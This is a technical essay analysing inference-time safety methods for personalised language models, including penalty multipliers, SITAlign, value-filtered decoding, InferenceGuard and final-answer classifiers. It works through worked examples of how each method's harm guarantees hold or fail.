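With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the multiplier made almost no difference to best-of-20. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that GPT merges helpfulness and harmlessness into one impression of quality. GPT's two ratings had a correlation of 0.73 across methods, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. That is plausible, but the penalty may instead improve a cost model's scores more than it reduces harm a reader would notice. Having human judges count the harmful answers would help to settle the question.

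### Complete responses and single tokens

The multiplier gives an exact limit on average cost only if the decoder samples complete responses with the probabilities in the closed form. A simple way is to draw a response from the reference model, accept it with probability exp((s − M)/β), and draw again if it is rejected. Here s is the response's score, r − λc, and M is the highest possible score.

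For Ines's drain question, with the brevity reward, β = 1 and the multiplier of 0.083 that meets a budget of zero, the three answers have acceptance probabilities of 0.19, 0.51 and 1. Multiplying these by their reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 gives about 0.095, 0.205 and 0.1, for a total of 0.4. The harmful answer accounts for 0.1 of that total, or 25%, so the average cost is exactly zero.

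Chittepu and colleagues treat best-of-N as a sampler of this kind, but it only approximates one. At the same multiplier, the harmful answer still has the highest score of the three, so best-of-20 returns it whenever it appears among the 20 draws, which happens 88% of the time. A single prompt exaggerates the problem. Across many prompts, the Llama averages stayed close to the budget, though how close they stay depends on N. Chittepu and colleagues warn that an N smaller than the number of calibration responses makes the multiplier too strict, and recommend an N at least as large. By the same reasoning, a much larger N could make the multiplier too lenient.

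Steering token by token departs from the closed form in a more basic way. To match it, a decoder would have to multiply each next token's probability by the average of exp((r − λc)/β) over every possible ending, which is infeasible to compute for long text. Practical decoders instead estimate a score for the unfinished response and exponentiate that. This gives different probabilities because exponentiating an average score is not the same as averaging the exponentiated scores.

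Suppose that 14% of the reference model's responses open with X, which always leads to a harmful answer that scores 1 after the penalty. The rest open with Y and are harmless, and half of them score 0 and half score 2. With β = 1, the closed form multiplies the probability of Y by (1 + e²)/2 ≈ 4.2 and that of X by e ≈ 2.7 before normalisation, so the harmful answer has a probability of 9.5%, within a 10% budget. The expected score is 1 for both openings, so a decoder that uses it leaves their probabilities unchanged, and the harmful answer stays at 14%.

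Chittepu and colleagues accept this and call their multiplier a principled heuristic for token-level methods. They check the budget only for best-of-N. The three token-level methods they tested were more harmless than the starting model but less helpful by the reward model's scores. CD-Q, which learns to predict the reward of the finished response, was the strongest. The other two did worse, probably because one uses a model trained on complete responses to score unfinished text, and the other assumes that every opening of a preferred response is itself preferable.

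Kim and colleagues advise screening finished answers for a similar reason. They cite earlier work showing that, under certain conditions, no token-by-token model can reproduce the distribution of responses that remains after a filter removes some complete ones.

### Why a multiplier doesn't transfer between users

Chittepu and colleagues tested a single general helpfulness reward. A personalised service has a different reward for each user, and one multiplier λ won't work for all of them. The budget d in the slope formula is the same for everyone, but the average cost depends on the reward, because the reward helps determine which responses the model gives. A λ that makes the slope zero for one reward therefore won't generally make it zero for another.

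Suppose Ines's service calibrates λ = 0.083 for the brevity reward on her drain question and then uses it for two other users. One cares only about friendliness, and the other cares about brevity twice as much:

| Personal reward | Average cost at λ = 0.083 | Slope | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 0 | 0 | 0.083 |
| Friendliness | −0.60 | +0.60 | 0 |
| Brevity, counted double | +1.12 | −1.12 | 0.39 |

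The penalty disadvantages the user who wants friendly answers, even though the budget doesn't require it for that user. The user who wants very short answers gets the toxic-gas advice 53% of the time.

How much the multiplier has to change depends on whether the added reward favours harmful answers. Adding a small amount of a new reward u changes the average cost in proportion to the covariance of u and c. To stay at the budget, λ has to rise at a rate of Cov(u, c)/Var(c), the slope of a regression of the new reward on the cost. For Ines, the harmful answer scores about 1.3 more for brevity than the harmless ones on average, and its cost c is 4 higher. Each extra unit of weight on brevity therefore adds about 0.33 to the multiplier at first, and a little less as the weight grows. A personal reward unrelated to harm needs almost no adjustment.

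Giving every user the highest multiplier that any single reward needs would overpenalise most of them. That multiplier could still be too low for a blend of two rewards, as the earlier log-averaging example showed.

Calibrating separately for each user may be practical. The 40,000 sampled responses come from the reference model, so the developer can reuse them and their costs for every user and compute only the personal scores anew. With Drift's attributes, the developer could score each response once per attribute, then compute any user's reward as a weighted sum of the stored scores.

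Strong personal rewards would still be a problem, because they can favour responses that the calibration sample missed. A harmful response with a 1% reference probability has an 82% chance of not appearing among 20 samples. If Ines's reward makes that response ten times as likely, the calibration will usually not have included it.

### Thresholds in place of weights

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) sets the multiplier while the model writes, so it accounts for the current reward. Its method, SITAlign, is based on the psychologist Herbert Simon's idea that people often pursue one goal and accept anything good enough on the others. For Ines, the goal might be a blend of brevity and friendliness, with harmlessness as the requirement.

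At each token, the method uses two predictions for every candidate z: the main reward Q₁(z) and the safety reward Q₂(z) that the finished response would earn. It looks for new next-token probabilities that maximise the average of Q₁ minus β times the KL divergence from the model's original probabilities, subject to the average of Q₂ being at least a threshold t. The solution has the familiar form

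q(z) ∝ p₀(z) · exp((Q₁(z) + λQ₂(z))/β),

but λ now depends on the prompt and on the text so far. Where the main reward already leads to safe text, λ is zero. Further requirements each get their own multiplier.

Finding the exact λ at every token would take an iterative search, which the paper describes as too slow. It instead replaces the sum that normalises the probabilities with a quadratic approximation around λ = 0 and solves that in one step. The resulting λ can be far too small. Suppose two tokens are equally likely and have the same main reward, but one leads to a safe ending 99% of the time and the other 20%. With β = 1 and a threshold of 0.9, the exact λ is about 2.6. The paper's formula, applied to the safety term alone, divides the shortfall in average safety (0.9 − 0.595) by the average of Q₂² (0.51) and gives 0.6. Using that value raises average safety only to 0.69, still below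 the threshold. The formula also gives a different λ if a developer adds the same constant to every safety score and to the threshold, although this doesn't change which responses are acceptable.

The paper proves bounds on the method's loss in the Lagrangian, which is the main reward plus each constraint's margin times its multiplier. A small loss there doesn't guarantee that the safety requirement is met, because a higher reward can offset a violation.

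To show that meeting a harmlessness threshold can be enough, the researchers sampled responses from Zephyr-7B-β, an open chat model, and scored them with a harmlessness reward model on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the responses that scored −12 or higher to be harmless. The researchers argue that raising the score above −12 brings little further benefit, so a decoder should aim for −12 and then concentrate on helpfulness.

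That threshold is loose as a safety limit. Even if every response met it, up to one in ten could still be harmful. SITAlign also constrains the average score over possible endings, which would be −12 if a third of them scored −36 and the rest scored 0.

The main experiment compared SITAlign with Shi and colleagues' multi-objective decoding on prompts from a safety dataset. The researchers used GPT-4 to compare each method's answers with a baseline model's, and measured how often each method won or tied. SITAlign's win-or-tie rate was 22.3% higher for helpfulness and met the required 50% for harmlessness, though multi-objective decoding had a higher rate for harmlessness. SITAlign therefore gained helpfulness partly by giving up harmlessness above the threshold, as its design intends. Whether that is a good trade depends on how safe the baseline is, because a 50% rate means only that half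 of the answers were at least as harmless as the baseline's.

Raising the threshold made answers slightly more harmless up to a point and less helpful throughout. The paper doesn't report how often the constraint held at individual tokens.

### A safety limit at every step

SITAlign's constraint can be turned into a guarantee about whole responses if the safety score is the chance of a safe ending. Einbinder and colleagues define this value for any policy, meaning any rule for choosing the next token. Let V_q(s) be the chance that the finished response is safe if policy q writes everything after the unfinished response s. The per-step expected constraint requires, for every s that q can reach,

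Σ q(z | s) · V_q(s, z) ≥ c,

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens z, V_q(s, z) is the value after adding z, and c is the required level.

The left side equals V_q(s), because the chance of a safe ending is the average of the chances after each possible next token, weighted by how likely q is to choose it. When s is the empty response, before the first token, the constraint therefore requires V_q(s), the chance that the whole response will be safe, to be at least c. A per-step limit of 99% thus gives the per-prompt guarantee with ε = 1%, and this guarantee doesn't get weaker for longer responses.

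The constraint requires a chance of at least c after every opening the model can reach, so unlike a limit on the whole response, it also covers openings the model rarely writes.

All this depends on using V_q, the value for the policy q that the service actually runs, but the decoder needs V_q to choose q. In principle, a developer could solve this by working backwards from the last token, where the response is complete and is either safe or harmful. This is infeasible with a vocabulary of thousands of tokens and hundreds of steps.

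### Values estimated for a different policy

To estimate its values, SITAlign has another model, called a baseline policy, finish the response, then scores the result. In the simplest version, each reward has a baseline already tuned for it, so the harmlessness values come from a model tuned for harmlessness. If no such model exists, the method reweights samples from a model tuned for a different reward.

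If μ is the model that supplied the values, the program checks

Σ q(z | s) · V_μ(s, z) ≥ c.

This is the chance of a safe response if q writes one more token and μ writes the rest. But μ never takes over, because q also chooses the next token under the influence of the personal reward, and the program again assumes that μ will finish.

Suppose an answer has ten sentences and a single harmful sentence makes it harmful. The baseline μ writes a harmful sentence once in 10,000, so the answer's value is close to 1 while it is clean. After a harmful sentence, the value is 0. Ines's personal reward strongly favours harmful sentences, perhaps because they are shorter. With c = 0.9, the program lets q write one about 10% of the time at each step, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The chance that all ten sentences are clean is then 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so nearly two-thirds of the answers are harmful even though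 every check on a clean answer passed.

Using the policy's own values would have exposed this before the first sentence, because V_q was 0.35 from the start.

Borrowed values would cause no problem if the program could meet the constraint at every unfinished response through the last token, because V_μ and V_q agree there. It can't, because an average allows some tokens that leave no safe way to continue. After a harmful sentence, no next token can bring the value back to 0.9, so the program must continue anyway or stop.

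The error can also go the other way if μ is less safe than the steered model. Its values are then too low, and the program changes answers that would have been fine. This reduces helpfulness but doesn't put the safety limit at risk.

A personalised service is likely to reuse a value function trained on another policy, because training one for the deployed policy requires sampling many finished responses from it. Ines's steered model would need its own value function, and a new one each time she changed her preference weights.

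## Filtering tokens with a shared safety value function

A limit on the average safety of the next token fails with safety values borrowed from another model, because a personal model can keep taking the small risk that the average allows. Value-filtered decoding, which Einbinder and colleagues published in May 2026, instead checks each possible next token separately and removes any that is too risky. For Ines's service, the appeal would be training one safety value function on the reference model and using it for every user.

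### The rule and its safety floor

Let V(s) be the chance that the finished response is safe if the base model, here the unpersonalised reference model, writes everything after the unfinished response s. For a threshold c, the filtered model gives the next token z the probability

p_c(z | s) = p₀(z | s) / Z if V(s, z) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise.

Here p₀ is the base model's probability, V(s, z) is the value after adding z, and Z is the total probability of the tokens that pass. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 removes the third and raises the probabilities of the others to 0.625 and 0.375. Einbinder and colleagues prove that no other distribution avoiding the removed tokens has a smaller KL divergence from the base model.

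Their safety floor relies on exact values. The exact value of an unfinished response is the average of the values after each possible next token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Filtering out tokens with values below c removes the lowest values, so the average can't fall. Working backwards from the last token, Einbinder and colleagues show that after any opening the filter allows, the filtered model's chance of ending safely is at least c and at least as high as the base model's.

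### How often the filter interrupts a safe answer

Some of the answers that the filter changes would have ended safely anyway. Einbinder and colleagues prove that, among the base model's safe answers, the share whose value ever drops below c is at most

c/(1 − c) × the average of (1 − p)/p,

where p is the base model's chance of answering a prompt safely and the average runs over the prompts of the safe answers. Their proof uses a martingale, a random process whose expected next value is its current value. For a single prompt, simple counting gives the same bound.

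Suppose the base model writes 1,000 answers, 860 safe and 140 harmful, and the filter stops each answer the first time its value drops below c = 0.5. Fewer than half of the stopped answers would have ended safely, so the filter stops fewer safe answers than harmful ones. Since there are only 140 harmful answers, it stops fewer than 140 of the 860 safe ones, or about 16%. This limit falls to 4% at c = 0.2, but at c = 0.9 the limit is useless because it exceeds 100%.

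Estimated values can break this bound, so the researchers set the threshold with conformal risk control, a statistical method that uses a sample to choose a cutoff with a known error rate. They take safe answers written by the base model, record the lowest estimated value along each one, and pick the highest threshold that would have interrupted no more than a set number of them. With 860 safe answers and a target rate α of 5%, the limit is 42. If new answers come from the same source as the sample, the chance of interrupting the next safe answer is at most 5%, however poor the estimates are.

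### Measured safety and helpfulness

Einbinder and colleagues tested the filter on three small open models and three safety datasets. They estimated the values by training a small network on the model's internal activations, using 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 sampled answers each. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled the answers as safe or unsafe and also judged the final results. On a balanced sample of 280 answers, the researchers agreed with its labels 91.4% of the time.

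These are the results on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, where 84% of the base model's answers were harmless. At each step the program drew up to 40 candidate tokens. The last column shows how often none of them passed:

| Target rate α | Harmless | Helpful | Answers left unchanged | No candidate passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 0.5% |
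| 0.25 | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 1.5% |
| 0.45 | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 4.5% |
| 0.65 | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 9.5% |
| 0.85 | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 68.0% |

The standard errors are about 2 points for harmlessness and 3.5 for helpfulness, so the mildest setting had no measurable effect. Some of the loss in helpfulness is intended, because the judge counted refusing a harmful request as unhelpful.

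The three competing methods changed every answer, while the filter's answers stayed closest to the base model's. The filter balanced helpfulness and safety about as well as the other methods or better on two of the datasets, but it had no such advantage on the third, PKU-SafeRLHF.

Even the strictest settings left 4% of answers harmful, largely because the values are estimates. The estimated chance of a safe ending differed from the actual frequency by an average of 13 to 20 percentage points. Interrupting a safe answer can also make it harmful. In one example, the base model declined a request about Molotov cocktails and suggested learning about their history, but the filtered version went on to describe what one is made of.

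### Filtering and reweighting when the values are wrong

The usual alternative to filtering is exponential reweighting, which multiplies each token's probability by e^(λV) and rescales. Einbinder and colleagues compare how large each method's error can be when every value estimate is within η of the true value. They measure error by total variation, the largest difference between the intended and actual probabilities of any set of tokens.

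For reweighting, the total variation is at most tanh(λη/2), which is 24% for λ = 10 and η = 0.05. The filter can misclassify only tokens whose true value is within 0.05 of the threshold c, so its error is zero if there are none. But if the permitted tokens have a total probability of 70%, and half of that belongs to tokens just above c, the error can reach 50%. Which method is more robust therefore depends on how much probability belongs to tokens near the threshold.

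The researchers also compare the average true value of the tokens each method chooses when errors push every estimate towards the threshold and possibly across it. In one constructed case with c = 0.55, the filter's average was 0.24 higher than the reweighting method's with errors of 0.05, and 0.19 higher with errors of 0.20. Much of that advantage arises because the filter requires every token to reach c, while the reweighting method here only requires the average to reach it.

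A third test added random noise to the value estimates on real prompts. The filter gave harmless answers more often than controlled decoding, a reweighting method, in 14 of 15 comparisons. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter's rate of harmless answers fell from 93.5% without noise to 87.5% with the most noise, while controlled decoding stayed at 79.5%. However, controlled decoding ran at λ = 0.2, its mildest setting in the main experiments. At that setting, values between 0 and 1 can change the relative odds of two tokens by at most 22%, so noise could have little effect on its answers.

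### An exact filter works for every policy

The proof of the safety floor assumes that the base model chooses among the permitted tokens, so it doesn't cover the case where Ines's personal model chooses the riskiest permitted token every time. A different argument covers that case and gives a stronger result.

Suppose the values are exact, c is above zero, and the prompt's value is at least c. That value is an average of the values of the possible next tokens, so at least one of them has a value of at least c and is permitted. After any permitted token, the unfinished response still has a value of at least c, so there is always another permitted token until the response ends. A finished response's value is its safety score, which is 1 or 0. Only a score of 1 reaches c, so the last step permits only safe responses.

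The argument doesn't depend on how likely the program is to choose each permitted token. The no-harm guarantee therefore applies to a soup, a logit mixture or a model steered by a personal reward, as long as it chooses only permitted tokens. For every prompt that starts at or above the threshold, it will produce only safe responses, as defined by the scoring.

The policy also has to give at least one permitted token a positive probability at each step, or it can't continue. Language models normally give every token some probability, but many services keep only the few most likely tokens, which may not include a permitted one. Logit mixing can also remove a permitted token if just one component rules it out.

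The same argument applies to Einbinder and colleagues' filtered model, so with exact values their floor of c understates its safety. A threshold of 0.1 is then as safe as one of 0.9, and only lets the model get closer to a harmful ending before the filter blocks a token. In the earlier example of a ten-sentence answer, a limit on average safety left only 35% of answers clean, whereas the filter would keep all of them clean because a harmful sentence has a value of zero and falls below any positive threshold.

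The argument also holds whichever model's endings the values predict, as long as each value is the average of the next ones under that model and the last value equals the score. A developer with exact values for the reference model could use them for every user and every mixture.

A prompt can also start below the threshold, for instance if the base model answers it harmfully 95% of the time. If some first token passes the filter, perhaps the start of a refusal, the argument applies from that token on. If none passes, the program can pick the token with the highest value in the whole vocabulary. The value then never falls, so if it started above zero, the final score is 1. This fallback ignores personal preferences until some token passes again.

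The argument can fail when two filters run at once, because every available token may fail at least one of them. Suppose one filter covers dangerous advice and the other covers private information, both with a threshold of 0.5. The next token is equally likely to be A, which has a value of 1.0 for advice and 0.2 for privacy, or B, which has 0.2 for advice and 1.0 for privacy. The unfinished response has a value of 0.6 under each filter, but neither token passes both. A single value for the chance of avoiding both harms would have been at most 0.2, which would have exposed the problem earlier.

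### Personal models can lose the bound on interruptions

The limit on how often the filter interrupts safe answers no longer holds when one model defines the values and another writes the endings. The counting argument assumed that fewer than half of the stopped answers would have ended safely, which is true only if the same model does both.

Suppose the base model opens 2% of its answers with a blunt "Look," and only 40% of those end safely, compared with 99% of its other answers. With c = 0.5, the bound is about 2%. Ines likes directness, so her personal model opens 90% of its answers with "Look," and its answers end safely 99% of the time whichever way they open. The value after "Look," is still 0.4, because it reflects how the base model's answers end. The filter therefore removes that opening every time and interrupts 90% of her safe answers, so the answers she gets are safe but not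 in the style she asked for.

### Rare errors that a personal reward makes common

Safety can fail when the value function is estimated. Suppose the value function wrongly rates one harmful continuation as safe, and the base model produces it 0.1% of the time. The filter lets it through, but few users see it. If a personal reward multiplies its odds by e⁵, or about 148, the odds rise from 0.001 to about 0.149. The probability is then about 13%, although the value function and the filter's threshold have not changed.

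A factor of e⁵ is not extreme. In the earlier Drift example, one attribute raised a harmful reply's logit by 2.4 relative to a refusal. Two such attributes would raise it by 4.8.

For a user with a factor of e⁵, the probability of this continuation stays under 1% only if its probability under the base model is below about 0.007%. Showing that by sampling would take about 44,000 answers to a single prompt, none of them harmful.

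Training is also likely to miss errors of this kind. With 24 sampled answers per prompt, a continuation that occurs 0.1% of the time has a 2.4% chance of being sampled. The value network's estimates are therefore likely to be least reliable for text that the base model rarely writes, and a personal reward can make that text common. How much harm results depends on the reward. A reward unrelated to harm has no particular tendency to favour the filter's mistakes, but a reward for brevity might, as in Ines's drain question.

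### When no candidate on a short list passes

Checking every token in the vocabulary would be slow, so Einbinder and colleagues' program draws up to K candidates from the base model and takes the first one that passes. If all K fail, it uses the candidate with the highest estimated value. This fallback can break the guarantee even when the values are exact.

If the unfinished response has value V ≥ c, the base model gives permitted tokens a total probability of at least (V − c)/(1 − c). With c = 0.5 and V = 0.6, this minimum is 20%, and 40 draws almost always include a permitted token. With V = 0.51, the minimum is 2%, and 40 draws can miss every permitted token 45% of the time.

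A personal model can cause the same problem far from the threshold. Suppose the base model gives the permitted tokens 95% of the probability, but Ines's reward reduces that to 1%. Forty draws from her steered model then have a 67% chance of containing no permitted token. When that happens, the program takes the best of the forbidden candidates, and if that token has a value of zero, no later choice can make the answer safe.

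One remedy is to draw a second list from the reference model whenever the first one fails. If the values are exact and the value of the answer so far is at or above the threshold, the reference model always gives some permitted token a positive probability. Another remedy is to discard the unfinished answer and return a fixed refusal.

Longer candidate lists don't always help. On HH-RLHF at α = 0.85, no candidate passed in about 70% of cases, whether K was 10 or 80, probably because the estimated values of all the available tokens were below the calibrated threshold. With exact values, this can't happen unless the prompt started below the threshold. It can happen with estimates because the estimate at one step may not equal the average of the estimates over the possible next tokens.

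### Recalibrating for each personal policy

Conformal risk control can restore the limit on needless interruptions for a particular user. The developer samples, say, 1,000 answers from Ines's steered model, labels them, and sets the threshold from the lowest estimated values of the safe ones. The limit then applies to her current preference weights, and the developer would need a new sample if she changed them.

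For a user like Ines, recalibration may lower the threshold a lot. In the "Look," example, 90% of her safe answers pass through a value of 0.4, so the threshold has to drop to 0.4 or below to interrupt only 5% of them. Lowering it doesn't reduce safety if the values are exact, but if they are estimates, it lets through more harmful tokens whose estimated values are slightly too high.

Calibrating the threshold on safe answers doesn't limit how often the model gives harmful ones. Choosing a threshold that catches 95% of a sample of harmful answers from the steered model doesn't either, because after the filter blocks a token, the model writes new text that wasn't in the sample. That text can also be harmful, as in the Molotov example. To measure the rate of harmful answers, the developer has to sample from the steered model with the filter running. As with any other mixture, showing that the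 rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no harmful answer for each set of weights.

### A running harm budget

InferenceGuard, the decoder that Ji and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures harm as it accumulates instead of relying only on a prediction of how the answer will end. A journal version, *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time*, followed in 2026, but the details and figures here come from the 2025 version.

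The decoder tracks the remaining harm budget and uses it to help choose the next token. It starts with a budget of d, subtracts the safety cost of each new token, and divides the result by a discount factor of 0.999, which has little effect on short answers. With a budget of 10, text with a safety cost of 4 leaves 6, and further text with a cost of 7 exceeds the limit.

In theory, an over-budget answer has an infinite cost, and every other answer's cost is minus its reward. If the best decoding rule has a finite average cost, it never gives an over-budget answer, because any positive probability of one would make the average infinite.

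The theorem assumes that costs are bounded and vary regularly with the model's internal state, and that this state contains everything needed to predict later costs. It also assumes that some rule always stays within budget, since otherwise every average would be infinite.

None of these assumptions concerns a particular user. If a developer replaces the task reward with Ines's personal reward, the best rule for her also stays within budget, because no reward can make up for an infinite cost. This is an advantage over a penalty multiplier, which the developer has to adjust for each reward. But the theorem describes the exact solution for one reward, and the developer has to solve the problem again for each user.

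A real program uses a large finite penalty, which is enough if it exceeds the largest possible difference in reward between two answers. If the penalty is 10 and a heavily weighted personal reward is 12 higher for an over-budget answer than for one within budget, the program will choose the over-budget answer.

### What the learned critic predicts

The working system samples 128 continuations of 32 tokens from the base model, scores them, keeps the best quarter, and repeats. The scores for unfinished answers come from the critic, a network with about 0.7 billion parameters that predicts whether the finished answer will stay within the safety budget and how good it will be. If no continuation looks safe, the system samples again, avoiding the tokens it has already tried in each position. After the second round, it proceeds with the continuations it has, even if none looks safe.

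Ji and colleagues compared it with methods that add a penalty to the score, including best-of-N. They used test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and a budget of 10:

| Method | Within budget | Average cost | Average reward | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, unmodified | 29.5% | 1.33 | 6.15 | 1.1 |
| Alpaca-7B, best-of-500 with a penalty of 10 | 54.0% | −1.44 | 5.51 | 145 |
| Alpaca-7B, InferenceGuard | 91.0% | −1.01 | 6.81 | 71 |
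| Beaver-7B-v3, unmodified | 75.9% | −2.89 | 5.83 | 1.2 |
| Beaver-7B-v3, best-of-200 with a penalty | 85.8% | −3.62 | 6.61 | 58 |
| Beaver-7B-v3, InferenceGuard | 100% | −2.94 | 10.27 | 39 |

On both models, the penalty produced a lower average cost than InferenceGuard but more answers over the limit. Ranking the methods by average cost would therefore have put the less safe one first. If the 100% figure covers all 3,400 prompts in the test set, it is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 0.09%.

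The negative averages show that some costs in the experiment were below zero, although the theorem assumes that costs are never negative. Harmless text with a negative cost can offset earlier costs. For example, a passage with a cost of 12 followed by text with a cost of −3 has a total cost of 9, which is within the limit even though the answer exceeded it partway through.

The cost of the text so far depends only on the text, so it is valid for every policy. The critic, however, was trained on five base-model answers per training prompt, so it predicts how the base model would finish. If the program samples from Ines's steered model, the critic may rate an opening as safe even though her model usually uses up the rest of the budget after it.

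When that happens, the critic's error leads to wasted searching and over-budget answers, but the program can detect those answers because it measures each finished answer's actual cost. About 9% of the Alpaca answers went over the limit, and a developer could have replaced each one with a refusal. The theorem doesn't require this step, but it would keep every answer within the measured budget, whatever the critic predicted and whichever model wrote the text.

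### Checking the finished response

That last step also works without a value function or a critic. The service lets any model write a complete answer, runs a safety classifier on it, and blocks it if the classifier rates it as harmful. Einbinder and colleagues point out that such a check doesn't determine what the model should write instead. But it requires no assumption about how an unfinished answer will continue, and the classifier rates a given text the same whichever soup, mixture or steered model wrote it. With a perfect classifier, the check gives the no-harm guarantee for every policy, even on prompts where the base model is always harmful.

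What the service does with a blocked answer affects how much harm remains. Suppose the classifier misses 5% of harmful answers and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones. The service can either refuse or keep drawing new answers until one passes:

| Harmful answers before the check | Harmful after the check, with refusals | Harmful after the check, with redrawing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
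| 90% | 4.5% | 31% |

Redrawing a blocked answer spreads its probability over the answers that pass, including the harmful ones the classifier missed, much as rescaling does in a log-average. Refusing instead adds no harm, so a check that refuses can never make a policy more harmful.

The classifier gives an answer the same verdict whichever policy produced it, but its miss rate still depends on the policy. If it misses one particular harmful answer, a personal reward that raises that answer's probability from 0.1% to 13% makes the check fail, just as it makes the filter fail. A developer therefore has to measure the miss rate on answers from the personalised models. This is simpler than testing a value function because it uses only complete answers, which people can label directly, and one labelled collection can include answers from many users' models.

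The check also prevents the user from seeing any text until the whole answer has passed, and blocking an answer wastes the computation that produced it. A token filter acts while the model is still writing and often turns a dangerous answer into a usable one. If both were used, the filter would reduce the number of blocked answers and the check would catch some of the filter's mistakes. The two should use separately trained classifiers, because a check trained on the same labels as the filter would probably miss many of the same harmful answers.
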